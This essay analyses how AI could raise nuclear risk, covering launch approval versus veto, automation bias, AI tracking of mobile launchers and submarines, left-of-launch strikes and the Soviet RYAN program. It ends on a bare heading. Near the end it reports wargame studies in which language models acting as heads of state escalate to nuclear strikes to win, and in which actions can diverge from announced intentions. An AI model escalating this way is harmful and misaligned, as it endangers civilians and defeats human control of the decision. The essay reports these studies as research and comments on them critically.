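These rates are only illustrative, but they show how much can depend on the default. At these rates, even if a supervisor stops four out of five mistaken launches, the chance of at least one happening over 30 years is nearly 50%.

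Approval is safer than a veto only if the human is willing to refuse. If officers and leaders trusted the machine so much that they approved 20 per cent of false alarms, the 30-year risk under approval would be 45 per cent, the same as under the veto in the table.

That comparison is a little unfair to approval, because a human who trusts the machine too much will also fail to veto. Suppose that the human cannot act in time in 20 per cent of alarms, and wrongly believes 20 per cent of the false ones among the rest. Under approval, a false alarm leads to a launch only if the human can act and believes it, which happens 16 per cent of the time. Under a veto, the launch also goes ahead whenever the human cannot act, so the total is 36 per cent. Over 30 years the risks are about 38 per cent and 67 per cent. If the human makes the same judgments in both systems, automation bias raises the risk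 in both, but the difference in launch risk per false alarm is always the chance that the human cannot act in time.

In a real attack, a veto has the advantage over approval because the state still retaliates if the human cannot act in time. A veto raises the rate of prompt retaliation in real attacks by 20 percentage points, but it also raises the rate of mistaken launches in false alarms by 20 points. Which is better depends on how likely an alarm is to be real. At the peacetime figure of 1 per cent, the veto is better only if failing to answer an attack is more than about 100 times as bad as launching by mistake. At the crisis figure of 91 per cent, failing to answer would need to be only a tenth as bad.

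This may tempt a state to use approval in peacetime and switch to a veto in a crisis. Its leaders would then rely heavily on their own estimate of the danger. If the crisis also made false alarms ten times as common, the two errors would have to be about equally harmful for the veto to be worthwhile.

A state with a few exposed launchers and one leader might never be able to retaliate, so it would give more weight to the risk of an unanswered attack than the United States would. People within one country can disagree too. Chambers and colleagues stress what a state loses if its enemies doubt that it can respond promptly, while the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts outside the US government would give up prompt launch because they fear an accidental war.

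### How readily people trust the machine

Nobody has measured how often a president would wrongly approve a launch. The closest evidence is on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a monitoring task alone with people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The people working alone did better, as Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged, which the researchers called errors of omission. They also made errors of commission, following the aid's advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were completely valid.

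Both errors can occur in a launch decision. A president who approves a strike because the computer recommends it, even though the radars show nothing, commits an error of commission. Errors of omission are a particular danger for someone with a veto, who has to notice a fault the machine has not reported and act before the countdown ends.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later ran a survey experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew only a little about AI tended to be overconfident in it and were more likely to defer to it. Greater knowledge and experience reduced this bias. The result gives some support for training, though the participants were members of the public who were not facing an attack.

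During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz attributes these deaths to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. The crews were trained soldiers with real weapons who had very little time and feared incoming missiles, so their situation was closer to a nuclear warning than any laboratory task is. But two shootdowns cannot show how often operators defer to a machine, and a Patriot crew does not have a president's reasons for hesitating.

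In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about acting on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. It is weaker evidence of automation bias than the Patriot cases, because human analysts working from the same bad intelligence might have chosen the same target.

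During Cold War false alarms, officers repeatedly rejected what the computers reported, but they had unusually good clues that the reports were wrong. In June 1980, the missile counts changed at random, different command posts saw different attacks, and one screen showed that missiles had already landed, though nobody had heard an explosion. A modern system that reconciled its data, showed the same picture on every screen and explained its conclusion fluently would remove most of those clues, even when it was wrong.

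Horowitz describes how trust in a new technology may change over time. At first, people overestimate how well it works, so automation bias is most likely at this stage. Accidents and disappointments then produce a "trust gap", in which the technology improves but people trust it too little. With experience they reach calibration, where their trust roughly matches its performance. His example of a trust gap is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating ones were available.

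Overtrust makes mistaken launches more likely under both approval and veto. Undertrust is also dangerous, because officers might ignore a program that correctly identified an alarm as false, or dismiss a real attack. Brown worried about the second danger in 1980, when he told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause "a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater also wondered whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of bad data. Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap might even be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

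The three stages are a rough guide at best. Petrov distrusted his satellites in their first year of service, when the model would predict overconfidence, and Horowitz accepts that individuals and organisations will differ. Calibration is also harder to reach in nuclear warning than in most fields. American crews had plenty of practice at recognising false signals, holding 1,544 routine conferences on harmless detections and other events in 1979, but no crew has ever had practice with a real nuclear missile attack. The right amount of trust also changes with the political situation, since the same alarm can justify 1 per cent confidence that an attack is under way in one month and 91 per cent in another.

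### When a mistaken launch is preemptive

A mistaken launch on warning would look like an unprovoked first strike to the country it hit, but it would not mean the attacker had a preemptive doctrine. Better sensors or a rule requiring radar confirmation could prevent that mistake, whereas leaders who mean to strike before the enemy launches would not be waiting for missiles to appear on radar.

One state's risk of launching by mistake can nevertheless make its rival quicker to fire. Suppose Tarsia has the warning system described above and ordinarily puts the chance of an attack by Norland at one in a million per day. Norland then adopts the veto system from the table, which has a 2 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake. That adds about 55 in a million to the daily chance of attack. When Tarsia's alarm sounds, the probability that Norland has launched is about 36 per cent instead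 of 1 per cent. If Norland had chosen human approval, with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the probability would be about 4 per cent.

Tarsia would have good reason to take its alarms more seriously, which would make it more likely to launch on a false one. Schelling found this spiral when he added imperfect warning systems to his model. But a 2 per cent annual risk is far below a preemption threshold of, say, 60 per cent, so Norland's veto system would not by itself give Tarsia a reason to strike first.

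Trying to gain more time could move a state closer to preemption. Chambers and colleagues recommend improving "pre-tactical warning", or spotting signs that an enemy is about to act, so that officials can prepare options sooner. If officials used these signs only for planning, a president could start thinking before the tenth minute. But a state that launched in response to them would have adopted preemption, even if a human approved every launch.

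## Check whether AI exposes the forces meant for retaliation

A state can keep a human in charge of every nuclear launch and still move toward striking first if AI helps it find the enemy's hidden weapons. This possibility is the main challenge to the view that only full autonomy matters. Suppose AI lets Norland's officers track each of Tarsia's truck-mounted launchers, but only Norland's president can order a launch. She used to believe that attacking Tarsia would bring ruinous retaliation, and now she has reason to doubt it. Tarsia's leaders know about the tracking, so they may fear that she might strike first.

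Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state could defeat an enemy's retaliation by destroying the weapons, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences. AI might help with all three. Most of the argument is about destroying mobile launchers and submarines, because an attacker already knows where the silos are.

### Hunting missiles on trucks

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks, which can leave their garrisons in a crisis and hide in tunnels or under netting. To destroy one, an attacker has to complete a chain of steps:

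1. Satellites, drones and radio receivers collect data on the areas where launchers might be.
2. Image-recognition software, trained on pictures of launchers, picks out vehicles that look like them.
3. Sensor-fusion software combines these sightings with other evidence, such as radio signals and the known habits of launcher crews, to judge which are real.
4. The sensors follow each launcher without losing it.
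5. Commanders send its position to a weapon, which has to arrive before the launcher has moved too far.

AI helps most with recognizing targets and combining data from different sources. Sam Winter-Levy, Lalwani's co-author, said in the same interview that the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can digest. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so pictures for training the software are easy to find.

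Because launchers are rare, even software that seldom makes mistakes can report more false launchers than real ones. If Tarsia has 100 launchers and a million other large trucks, software that wrongly flags one truck in a thousand will report about 1,000 false launchers, ten for every real one. Fusion, which combines data from different sources, is supposed to filter out these false reports.

Tracking a launcher after it has been found depends on how often a sensor can look at it. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes how cheap small satellites have made more frequent looks possible. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, two French SPOT satellites could photograph a given place once a day. Planet, a satellite company, now averages six passes a day with its 21 SkySat satellites and plans up to 30 passes. A truck driving at 40 kilometres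 an hour could travel 160 kilometres between pictures at six passes a day, and 32 kilometres at 30 passes. Radar satellites can also see at night and through cloud, when crews prefer to move.

Even with perfect tracking, the target can move while the weapon is in flight. In ten minutes, the same truck could travel up to 6.7 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. With a 30-minute flight, the area is nine times as large. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) uses a RAND model to estimate how many weapons an attacker would need. With a ten-minute flight from a submarine, destroying one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. If fired from close by, one or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles would be enough. Even conventional weapons might be enough from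 a few minutes away, but the attacker would first have to move them close to the launchers, which would alarm the defender.

The defender can also make each step harder. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald used a model of satellite tracking to argue that simple changes in how crews operate can keep mobile missiles safe today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. Lalwani's examples include netting over roads, decoy trucks and, in a war, shooting down satellites to create gaps in coverage.

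An enemy can also learn to fool machine learning. At one of the 2017 workshops behind Geist and Lohn's paper, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target launchers. Another group, which included an expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one AI model learns to make fakes that another cannot tell from the real thing. The second group expected states to use such methods to hide their launchers.

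### Hunting submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly search for submarines by listening. Modern submarines are so quiet that, according to Winter-Levy, they sometimes collide with one another.

An AI-aided search might begin where a submarine leaves port or passes through a narrow strait. Software would pick out faint engine sounds from the noise of the sea. It would combine them with readings from magnetic detectors, which respond to a steel hull, and from radar satellites, which might detect the submarine's slight wake on the surface. An underwater drone would then have to follow the submarine, and a weapon would have to be close enough to destroy it when the order came.

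Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also points to satellites that measure depth with laser pulses. In clear weather, these could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. But Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, and that only underwater drones could follow them consistently.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz doubts that such drones would be good enough. They have to be quiet, stay at sea for a long time and report what they find, with small batteries and poor underwater communications. Finding even British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known chokepoints, would require so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve, not just AI.

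History gives some reason to doubt that submarines are always safe. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that scholars have greatly exaggerated the difficulty of tracking submarines and mobile missiles, and that the United States had important successes in tracking them during and after the Cold War. At times it trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Winter-Levy attributes this to noisy Soviet submarines and narrow exits to the ocean, and says the advantage was never enough for a disarming strike.

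Land-based launchers may lose their protection before submarines do. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association expect this because swarms of reconnaissance drones are closer to being usable than sensors that would expose submarines underwater. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

### How many missiles survive

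Let *p* be the chance that an attack destroys a given launcher. If Tarsia has 100 launchers and the fate of each is independent of the others, the average number of survivors is 100(1 − *p*), and the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

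An attacker that can destroy nine launchers out of ten is therefore almost certain to leave some that can retaliate. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it can miss only about one in a thousand.

The value of *p* depends on finding a launcher, following it and hitting it. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, *p* is only about 97 per cent. Three launchers then survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is 5 per cent. AI that improves only one step has a limited effect. Suppose Norland finds 90 per cent of the launchers, and following and hitting each work 95 per cent of the time. About 19 launchers survive. If AI raises the share it finds to 99.9 per cent, about ten still survive.

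Three complications change the result even for an attacker with a *p* of 99.9 per cent. The numbers below are again only illustrative.

| Situation | Average number of missiles left to fire back | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|
| Each launcher's fate is independent | 0.1 | 90% |
| A 5% chance that Tarsia has fooled the whole tracking system, so that half its launchers survive | 2.6 | 86% |
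| Norland mistakes 2% of the real launchers for decoys and ignores them | 2.1 | 12% |
| A 20% chance that Tarsia launches everything on warning | 20 | 72% |

A shared failure hardly changes the chance of complete success, but it adds a 5 per cent chance of facing about 50 missiles. Such a failure could come from poisoned training data, a jammed satellite link or a kind of camouflage the software wasn't trained on. Norland can't check for it beforehand by testing the system in a real attack.

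Decoys, by contrast, make some retaliation very likely but usually leave Tarsia with only two or three missiles. This assumes Norland can tell most decoys from launchers. If it couldn't tell them apart, and Tarsia had 400 decoys, Norland would need 1,500 warheads to aim three at every target. With 300 warheads, it would hit about 20 real launchers and leave 80.

Launch on warning gives Tarsia the largest average retaliation, because it has a one-in-five chance of launching all 100 missiles at Norland in time. This is why a state with exposed forces finds the policy attractive, despite the risk of launching on a false alarm.

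An attacker can improve its odds of destroying a silo by using more warheads. According to the Belfer Center, an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If misses are independent, two of the 2017 warheads have a 99 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and three have a 99.9 per cent chance. Extra warheads are much less useful against a truck if the tracking system has the wrong location, because they may all miss.

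There are fewer submarines to destroy, but each miss matters more because, as Winter-Levy notes, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If Tarsia has ten at sea and Norland has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 60 per cent.

Missile defence could stop some of the missiles launched by the surviving forces. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, calls it "what makes the whole scheme viable" and describes the current American system as 44 interceptors that each work 55 per cent of the time. Against ten warheads, the United States could fire four interceptors at each. If the interceptors fail independently and no decoys confuse them, the chance of stopping all ten is about 66 per cent. Of 30 warheads, about ten would get through.

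### Two recent hunts

In the 1991 Gulf War, American pilots struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Israel did better against Iran in 2025. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles, and later ones only tens.

This was a severe blow to a conventional missile force, but a nuclear attacker could not accept two-thirds of the launchers surviving. Israel also had advantages that would be hard to reproduce against Russia or China, including years of spying and the attack drones it had already smuggled into Iran. Ukraine also used smuggled drones to hit Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Experts estimate that it may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of those in working order, but the bombers had no hardened shelters.

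China's long-range missiles may be more exposed than you would expect from their number. CSIS used a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate how many would survive an American first strike in the 2030s. Few mobile missiles would survive a peacetime attack. If American surveillance kept improving, a strike might leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads, even if China's force were on high alert and much larger than today's. Unless China launched the missiles in its new silos on warning, only two or three of them would survive.

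CSIS nonetheless thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit this weakness. Doing so would use up warheads needed to deter Russia, and many U.S. conventional missiles could not reach silos deep inside China. Much of China's exposure comes from accurate missiles, fixed garrisons and noisy submarines. AI would add to that exposure, but an analyst who sees Beijing moving toward launch on warning should not assume that AI is the reason.

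### Whether retaliation can be prevented

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) sets out much of the current case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. States have protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building more than an enemy can hit. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, better sensors have made hiding less effective, and arsenal cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to hit. They list AI as only one of the supporting technologies. They conclude that the United States should improve its ability to attack enemy nuclear forces and avoid reducing its own arsenal. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise found a growing ability to attack nuclear forces "even though they are mobile".

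Geist and Lohn focused on what an enemy believes AI can do rather than what it can actually do. They wrote that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". One that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does, they argued, because it could frighten the defender and tempt the attacker without being good enough to prevent retaliation.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (AI Frontiers), Pimpale makes the strongest recent case that a disarming strike could work, arguing that such a strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a state can always add missiles for less than its rival must spend to stop them. If AI did most of the design and engineering work and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the advantage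 would pass to the state building interceptors. A state with a large AI lead could then afford thousands of satellites and interceptors before its rival could respond. Pimpale expects this to become possible in the mid-2030s and estimates that the leader would need two to five years once its lead was large enough.

Faster AI progress could shorten the design work, but the leader would still have to manufacture and launch the hardware. Pimpale's more detailed study describes a system of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. A rival would almost certainly notice them, though the leader might disguise their purpose.

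Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that the attacker has to succeed against every kind of weapon almost simultaneously, while the defender needs only a few weapons to survive. Many of the defender's countermeasures are cheap and require no advanced AI. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed complete certainty about the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Horowitz stresses the delay between finding a launcher and hitting it. The political scientist James Fearon goes further and thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

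Winter-Levy and Lalwani allow that AI might advance so quickly that one state gains a decisive capability before others can adapt. Their argument is therefore strongest if progress is slow enough for states hiding their forces to respond.

The two sides are partly discussing different attacks. Pimpale thinks a strike would be easiest without warning in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. That would be a preventive strike or plain aggression. Preemption happens in a crisis, when the enemy has probably dispersed its forces. The attacker then has to find them again, which is when AI tracking matters most and is least likely to work.

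But a leader who expects to be attacked may accept a less complete success. In peacetime, ten surviving missiles are an excellent reason not to strike. In a crisis, the president of Norland might compare those ten missiles with the 100 she would face if Tarsia fired first. If losses were proportional to the number of missiles, her preemption threshold would be 10 per cent, even though retaliation would be virtually certain. The threshold would be much higher if she found the loss of ten cities almost as unbearable as the loss of 100, as she might. Still, the prospect that some weapons will survive deters a surprise attack in peacetime better than it deters preemption.

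### Stopping missiles before launch

American planners call attacks on missiles before they are fired "left of launch" because they fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. CSIS's *AI at the Nexus of Nuclear Deterrence* lists command networks, launchers and the chain of activities leading to a launch as targets. The methods include air strikes, sabotage, jamming and cyberattacks. AI could help find launch sites, predict the enemy's next move and choose how to interfere.

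The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term "left of launch" to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, which called for more affordable missile defence. In 2019 an official review added attacks on missiles before launch to US missile-defence plans. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the planned Golden Dome missile shield, has said left-of-launch counterattacks will be a core part of it.

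An American official could reasonably call this defence, since a missile destroyed on the ground kills nobody in the United States. Russia and China objected in a joint statement that Golden Dome would encourage the development of means for the "left-of-launch defeat of missile weapons". They have several reasons to read it as preparation for a first strike:

- The sensors and software that find a launcher about to fire can also find one that is not.
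- An interceptor system too small to stop a full attack might be able to stop the few missiles left after a first strike.
- A cyberattack on a command network usually requires access obtained in advance, so the victim may discover the intruder long before any war.
- Technology built to find North Korea's launchers could later be used against Russia's or China's, as Geist and Lohn point out.

A left-of-launch attack is preemption if leaders order it because they think the enemy is about to fire, whether they use a nuclear warhead, a conventional missile or a computer virus. A state could therefore acquire a preemptive option against nuclear forces without changing its nuclear doctrine. Geist and Lohn think conventional weapons would make the threat more believable, since a leader would hesitate less to use them. The state under attack might still respond with nuclear weapons while it could.

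Malware also has the testing problem. Winter-Levy observes that an attacker can't try it on the real network, because the trial might look like the start of a disarming attack. Malware might delay an enemy's response long enough to help an attack on the launchers, but relying on it alone would be risky.

### What the exposed state does

The claim that AI leads to preemption assumes that Tarsia, fearing for its launchers, will fire them first. Jack Shanahan, quoted in The New Republic, warns that a loss of confidence in retaliation could "increase incentives for preemptive strikes". This is possible, but Norland has a stronger incentive to strike first than Tarsia does. Norland's tracking system reduces the retaliation Norland would face but not the retaliation Tarsia would face, because Norland's submarines are as safe as before.

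If Tarsia fires first, it will probably be destroyed anyway. It might still fire first if its leaders were sure that an attack was coming and cared mainly about hurting Norland. They might also fire a few weapons to frighten Norland into ending a conventional war. Exposure mainly makes Tarsia more afraid of being attacked, because it knows that Norland is more tempted to strike.

Tarsia has several less drastic responses. It can send its launchers out of their garrisons sooner and keep them moving. CSIS's estimates for China suggest this helps considerably, but Norland may mistake the movement for preparation to attack.

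Tarsia can also build more launchers. If Norland has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, doubling their number from 100 to 200 cuts the chance that none survives from 37 to 13 per cent. But Tarsia would fall behind if Norland could add sensors and weapons more cheaply than Tarsia could add launchers.

A third response is launch on warning. Klare and Liang think a state that relies on mobile launchers might respond to a successful demonstration of drone swarms by putting more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning. Geist and Lohn believe something similar has already happened in Russia. Moscow once expected its mobile missiles to survive an attack, but anxiety about American threats to them seems to have led it to reinvest in the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile that Russia might have to launch before an attack arrived. Each Sarmat carries several warheads, so it is also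 a tempting target and a good weapon for a first strike.

Finally, Tarsia can let more people, or a machine, order the launch. Delegating authority to field commanders protects against the loss of the leader or of communications, but it also means more people could start a war by mistake. It doesn't protect a launcher that Norland has found.

These responses could begin before any tracking system works. Rendall and colleagues warn that fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis even if the fears were unjustified. Participants in the RAND workshops expected the greatest danger just after AI first made a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings would be most common.

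AI and cheap satellites can also reduce these fears, since a state that becomes better at hiding its forces has less reason to fire early. Fetter and Sankaran expect large constellations in low orbit to replace the few satellites that now provide early warning and strategic communications, which would make these services much harder to knock out. Russia and China could use underwater sensors to protect their own submarines, which tend to stay near home.

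### How exposure can lead to automation

Horowitz expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike to be the most tempted by risky uses of AI, and names North Korea and even Pakistan as candidates. AI offers speed and, in uncrewed vehicles, endurance, but it may be unreliable, and a state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from the risk. He also suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers fits its belief that its conventional forces are inferior, while confidence in American forces may explain why senior US officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks.

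If this is right, the sequence could begin with Norland's tracking software and end with Tarsia giving a machine authority to launch nuclear weapons, even if humans approved every step on Norland's side. The usual account of the danger has part of this sequence backwards, because it begins with a machine that can launch and asks whether preemption follows.

If Tarsia fears losing its leaders, it can automate retaliation with something like the Soviet Perimeter system. But AI tracking makes it fear losing its launchers, and such a system is of little use if they are destroyed. Tarsia would then be more tempted to automate launch on warning, which is more dangerous.

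Horowitz's argument is still a prediction, and he calls it an empirical question. Russia and North Korea are hard to learn from because both are autocracies as well as insecure nuclear powers, and he thinks autocrats may also turn to automation because they distrust their own armed forces. He also doubts that states would fully automate early warning, even if they were afraid of losing their leaders, because armed forces increasingly understand how algorithms fail. Tarsia might build more launchers instead.

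### Which controls help

Requiring the president of Norland to approve a launch does little to stop her from deciding to strike. The tracking system has changed her estimate of what would follow a strike, and she can act on that estimate without breaking any rule. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would require a human in the loop for AI targeting, a requirement that The New Republic dismisses as adding "a new button pusher". The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient.

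Human approval does give mobile launchers some protection. Geist and Lohn estimate that the opportunity to destroy them might last only minutes. If Norland's president needs ten minutes to hear the evidence and decide, many of these opportunities will pass. A government that gave commanders or software advance permission to strike could use them, and would look much more threatening to Tarsia. In Tarsia, human approval still reduces the risk that exposure leads to an automatic launch on a false alarm.

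Controls on tracking and strike forces address the problem more directly. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep certain weapons a minimum distance from mobile launchers. With longer flight times, an attacker would need many more warheads, and Tarsia would have less reason to fear a sudden attack. Klare and Liang want humans to oversee autonomous weapons at all times, and any weapons that lose contact with their controllers to switch themselves off. This would reduce the chance of a stray drone hitting a nuclear launcher and convincing Tarsia that a disarming attack had begun.

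People can also test the tracking system before a crisis by having one team hide decoys and launchers while another tries to find them. The president can then learn how often the software fails. Such tests might correct a false belief that a first strike would work, but they could not reproduce everything a real enemy might do. A very good result might also make the president more willing to order a first strike.

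Pimpale proposes treaties that limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but acknowledges that the leading state would have little reason to sign. Satellites would be especially hard to limit because states also want them for other purposes. Fetter and Sankaran note that the United States and China are building large constellations mainly to support conventional forces. Even if Norland bought its satellites to find tanks and ships, Tarsia would have to assume that they could also find its launchers.

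## Check whether AI advice makes leaders readier to strike first

Norland's president can keep sole authority over every launch and still strike first because software has convinced her that Tarsia is about to attack. This can happen without any change in either side's weapons. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks what being "in the loop" means if an American president is "informed only by screens driven by GPT".

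AI advice could push her toward striking first in three ways. It could raise her estimate of the chance of attack (*q*) past the preemption threshold. It could narrow the options she sees, so that she overlooks telephoning Tarsia's leaders or moving her own forces to safety. Or it could recommend escalation. Evidence for one of these effects does not establish the others. For example, we can't tell how accurately a program estimates the chance of attack from how often it recommends nuclear threats.

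### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

VRYAN, the Soviet program for forecasting an American first strike, was part of a wider intelligence effort that the KGB called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The added V stands for the Russian word for "surprise". In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told senior intelligence officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war, and ordered a worldwide search for the signs.

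People did most of the intelligence work. In February 1983, Moscow instructed KGB officers in London to look for lit windows and extra cars at government buildings, watch for blood-donor drives and follow officials who would take part in a decision to attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, later published the instructions. East German intelligence files contain a later list of 292 indicators, many of which had innocent explanations. Gordievsky said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as evidence and asked for more.

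The KGB's computer model measured Soviet strength on an index with American strength set at 100. It combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, according to a secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the US government declassified in 2015. Soviet analysts thought a score of 60 was enough to be safe from a first strike and would have liked 70. By 1984 the index stood at about 45, and they regarded anything below 40 as dangerous. The review also includes a claim that Moscow would have struck preemptively within weeks of the index falling below 40, but no known Soviet plan confirms it.

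Such a strike would have been preventive rather than preemptive, because an index of national strength cannot show that an attack is imminent. The index measured how weak the Soviet Union was, and its users inferred from that how likely the Americans were to attack.

Historians disagree about how much RYAN mattered in November 1983, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", though an American intelligence estimate of May 1984 had found that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles, who used Warsaw Pact archives, argued in 2020 that RYAN was still under development in 1983 and that the famous war scare was largely a myth. Nate Jones, who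 collected many of the declassified documents, takes the danger more seriously.

Schwartz and Horowitz's claim that biased data in the program contributed to the scare is therefore still disputed. Good evidence shows that the reporting system rewarded alarming reports. The evidence that the system brought Soviet leaders close to a first strike is much weaker, and the public record does not link the computer's index to the November alert.

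### Language models as heads of state

RYAN's computer produced a number, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also generate arguments for a course of action. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented countries, and most escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

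In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 but a much larger army.

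On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Nine games could run to 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three levels of escalation.

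| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95 per cent of games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

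The 95 per cent figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts every choice at or above a limited strike as nuclear use, but two of the higher options, "Strategic Nuclear Threat" and "Final Nuclear Warning", are threats. Random accidents in the simulation also replaced nuclear-level choices with more extreme ones 5 to 15 per cent of the time. Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's lesser choices into all-out war, which accounts for its entire 14 per cent in the last column. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from these results.

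The rules also rewarded escalation, so a model that escalated may have been playing the game well. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a one-sided attack could bring victory.

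GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited strike in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that appears restrained in tests without deadlines may not be restrained when a president has seven minutes to decide.

Very little of this escalation was preemptive. On the final turn of one game, GPT-5.2 was about to lose a contest over mineral deposits, so it ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. It explained that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and did not claim that a nuclear attack was coming.

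One of the seven storylines did test preemption, but its prompt favored striking first. It said that the enemy might launch within hours and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Gemini's deliberate all-out attack came on the fourth turn of one of these games, and Gemini justified it by repeating the prompt's warning that the window for preemption was closing. But Gemini also said the opponent was already using nuclear weapons, so although its reasoning was preemptive, its attack was not the first nuclear use of that war. Payne does not report how often a model used nuclear weapons first.

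The models' forecasts bear more directly on *q*. On Payne's scale, all-out conventional war scores 100 and a limited nuclear strike 450. On average, Gemini overestimated its opponents' next moves by 55 points, GPT-5.2 underestimated them by 43, and Claude was nearly right. If those errors carried over to a real crisis, Gemini's would push a president toward preemption and GPT-5.2's would leave her unprepared. A government's choice of model could therefore change the advice it receives about the same enemy.

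### Language models as advisers

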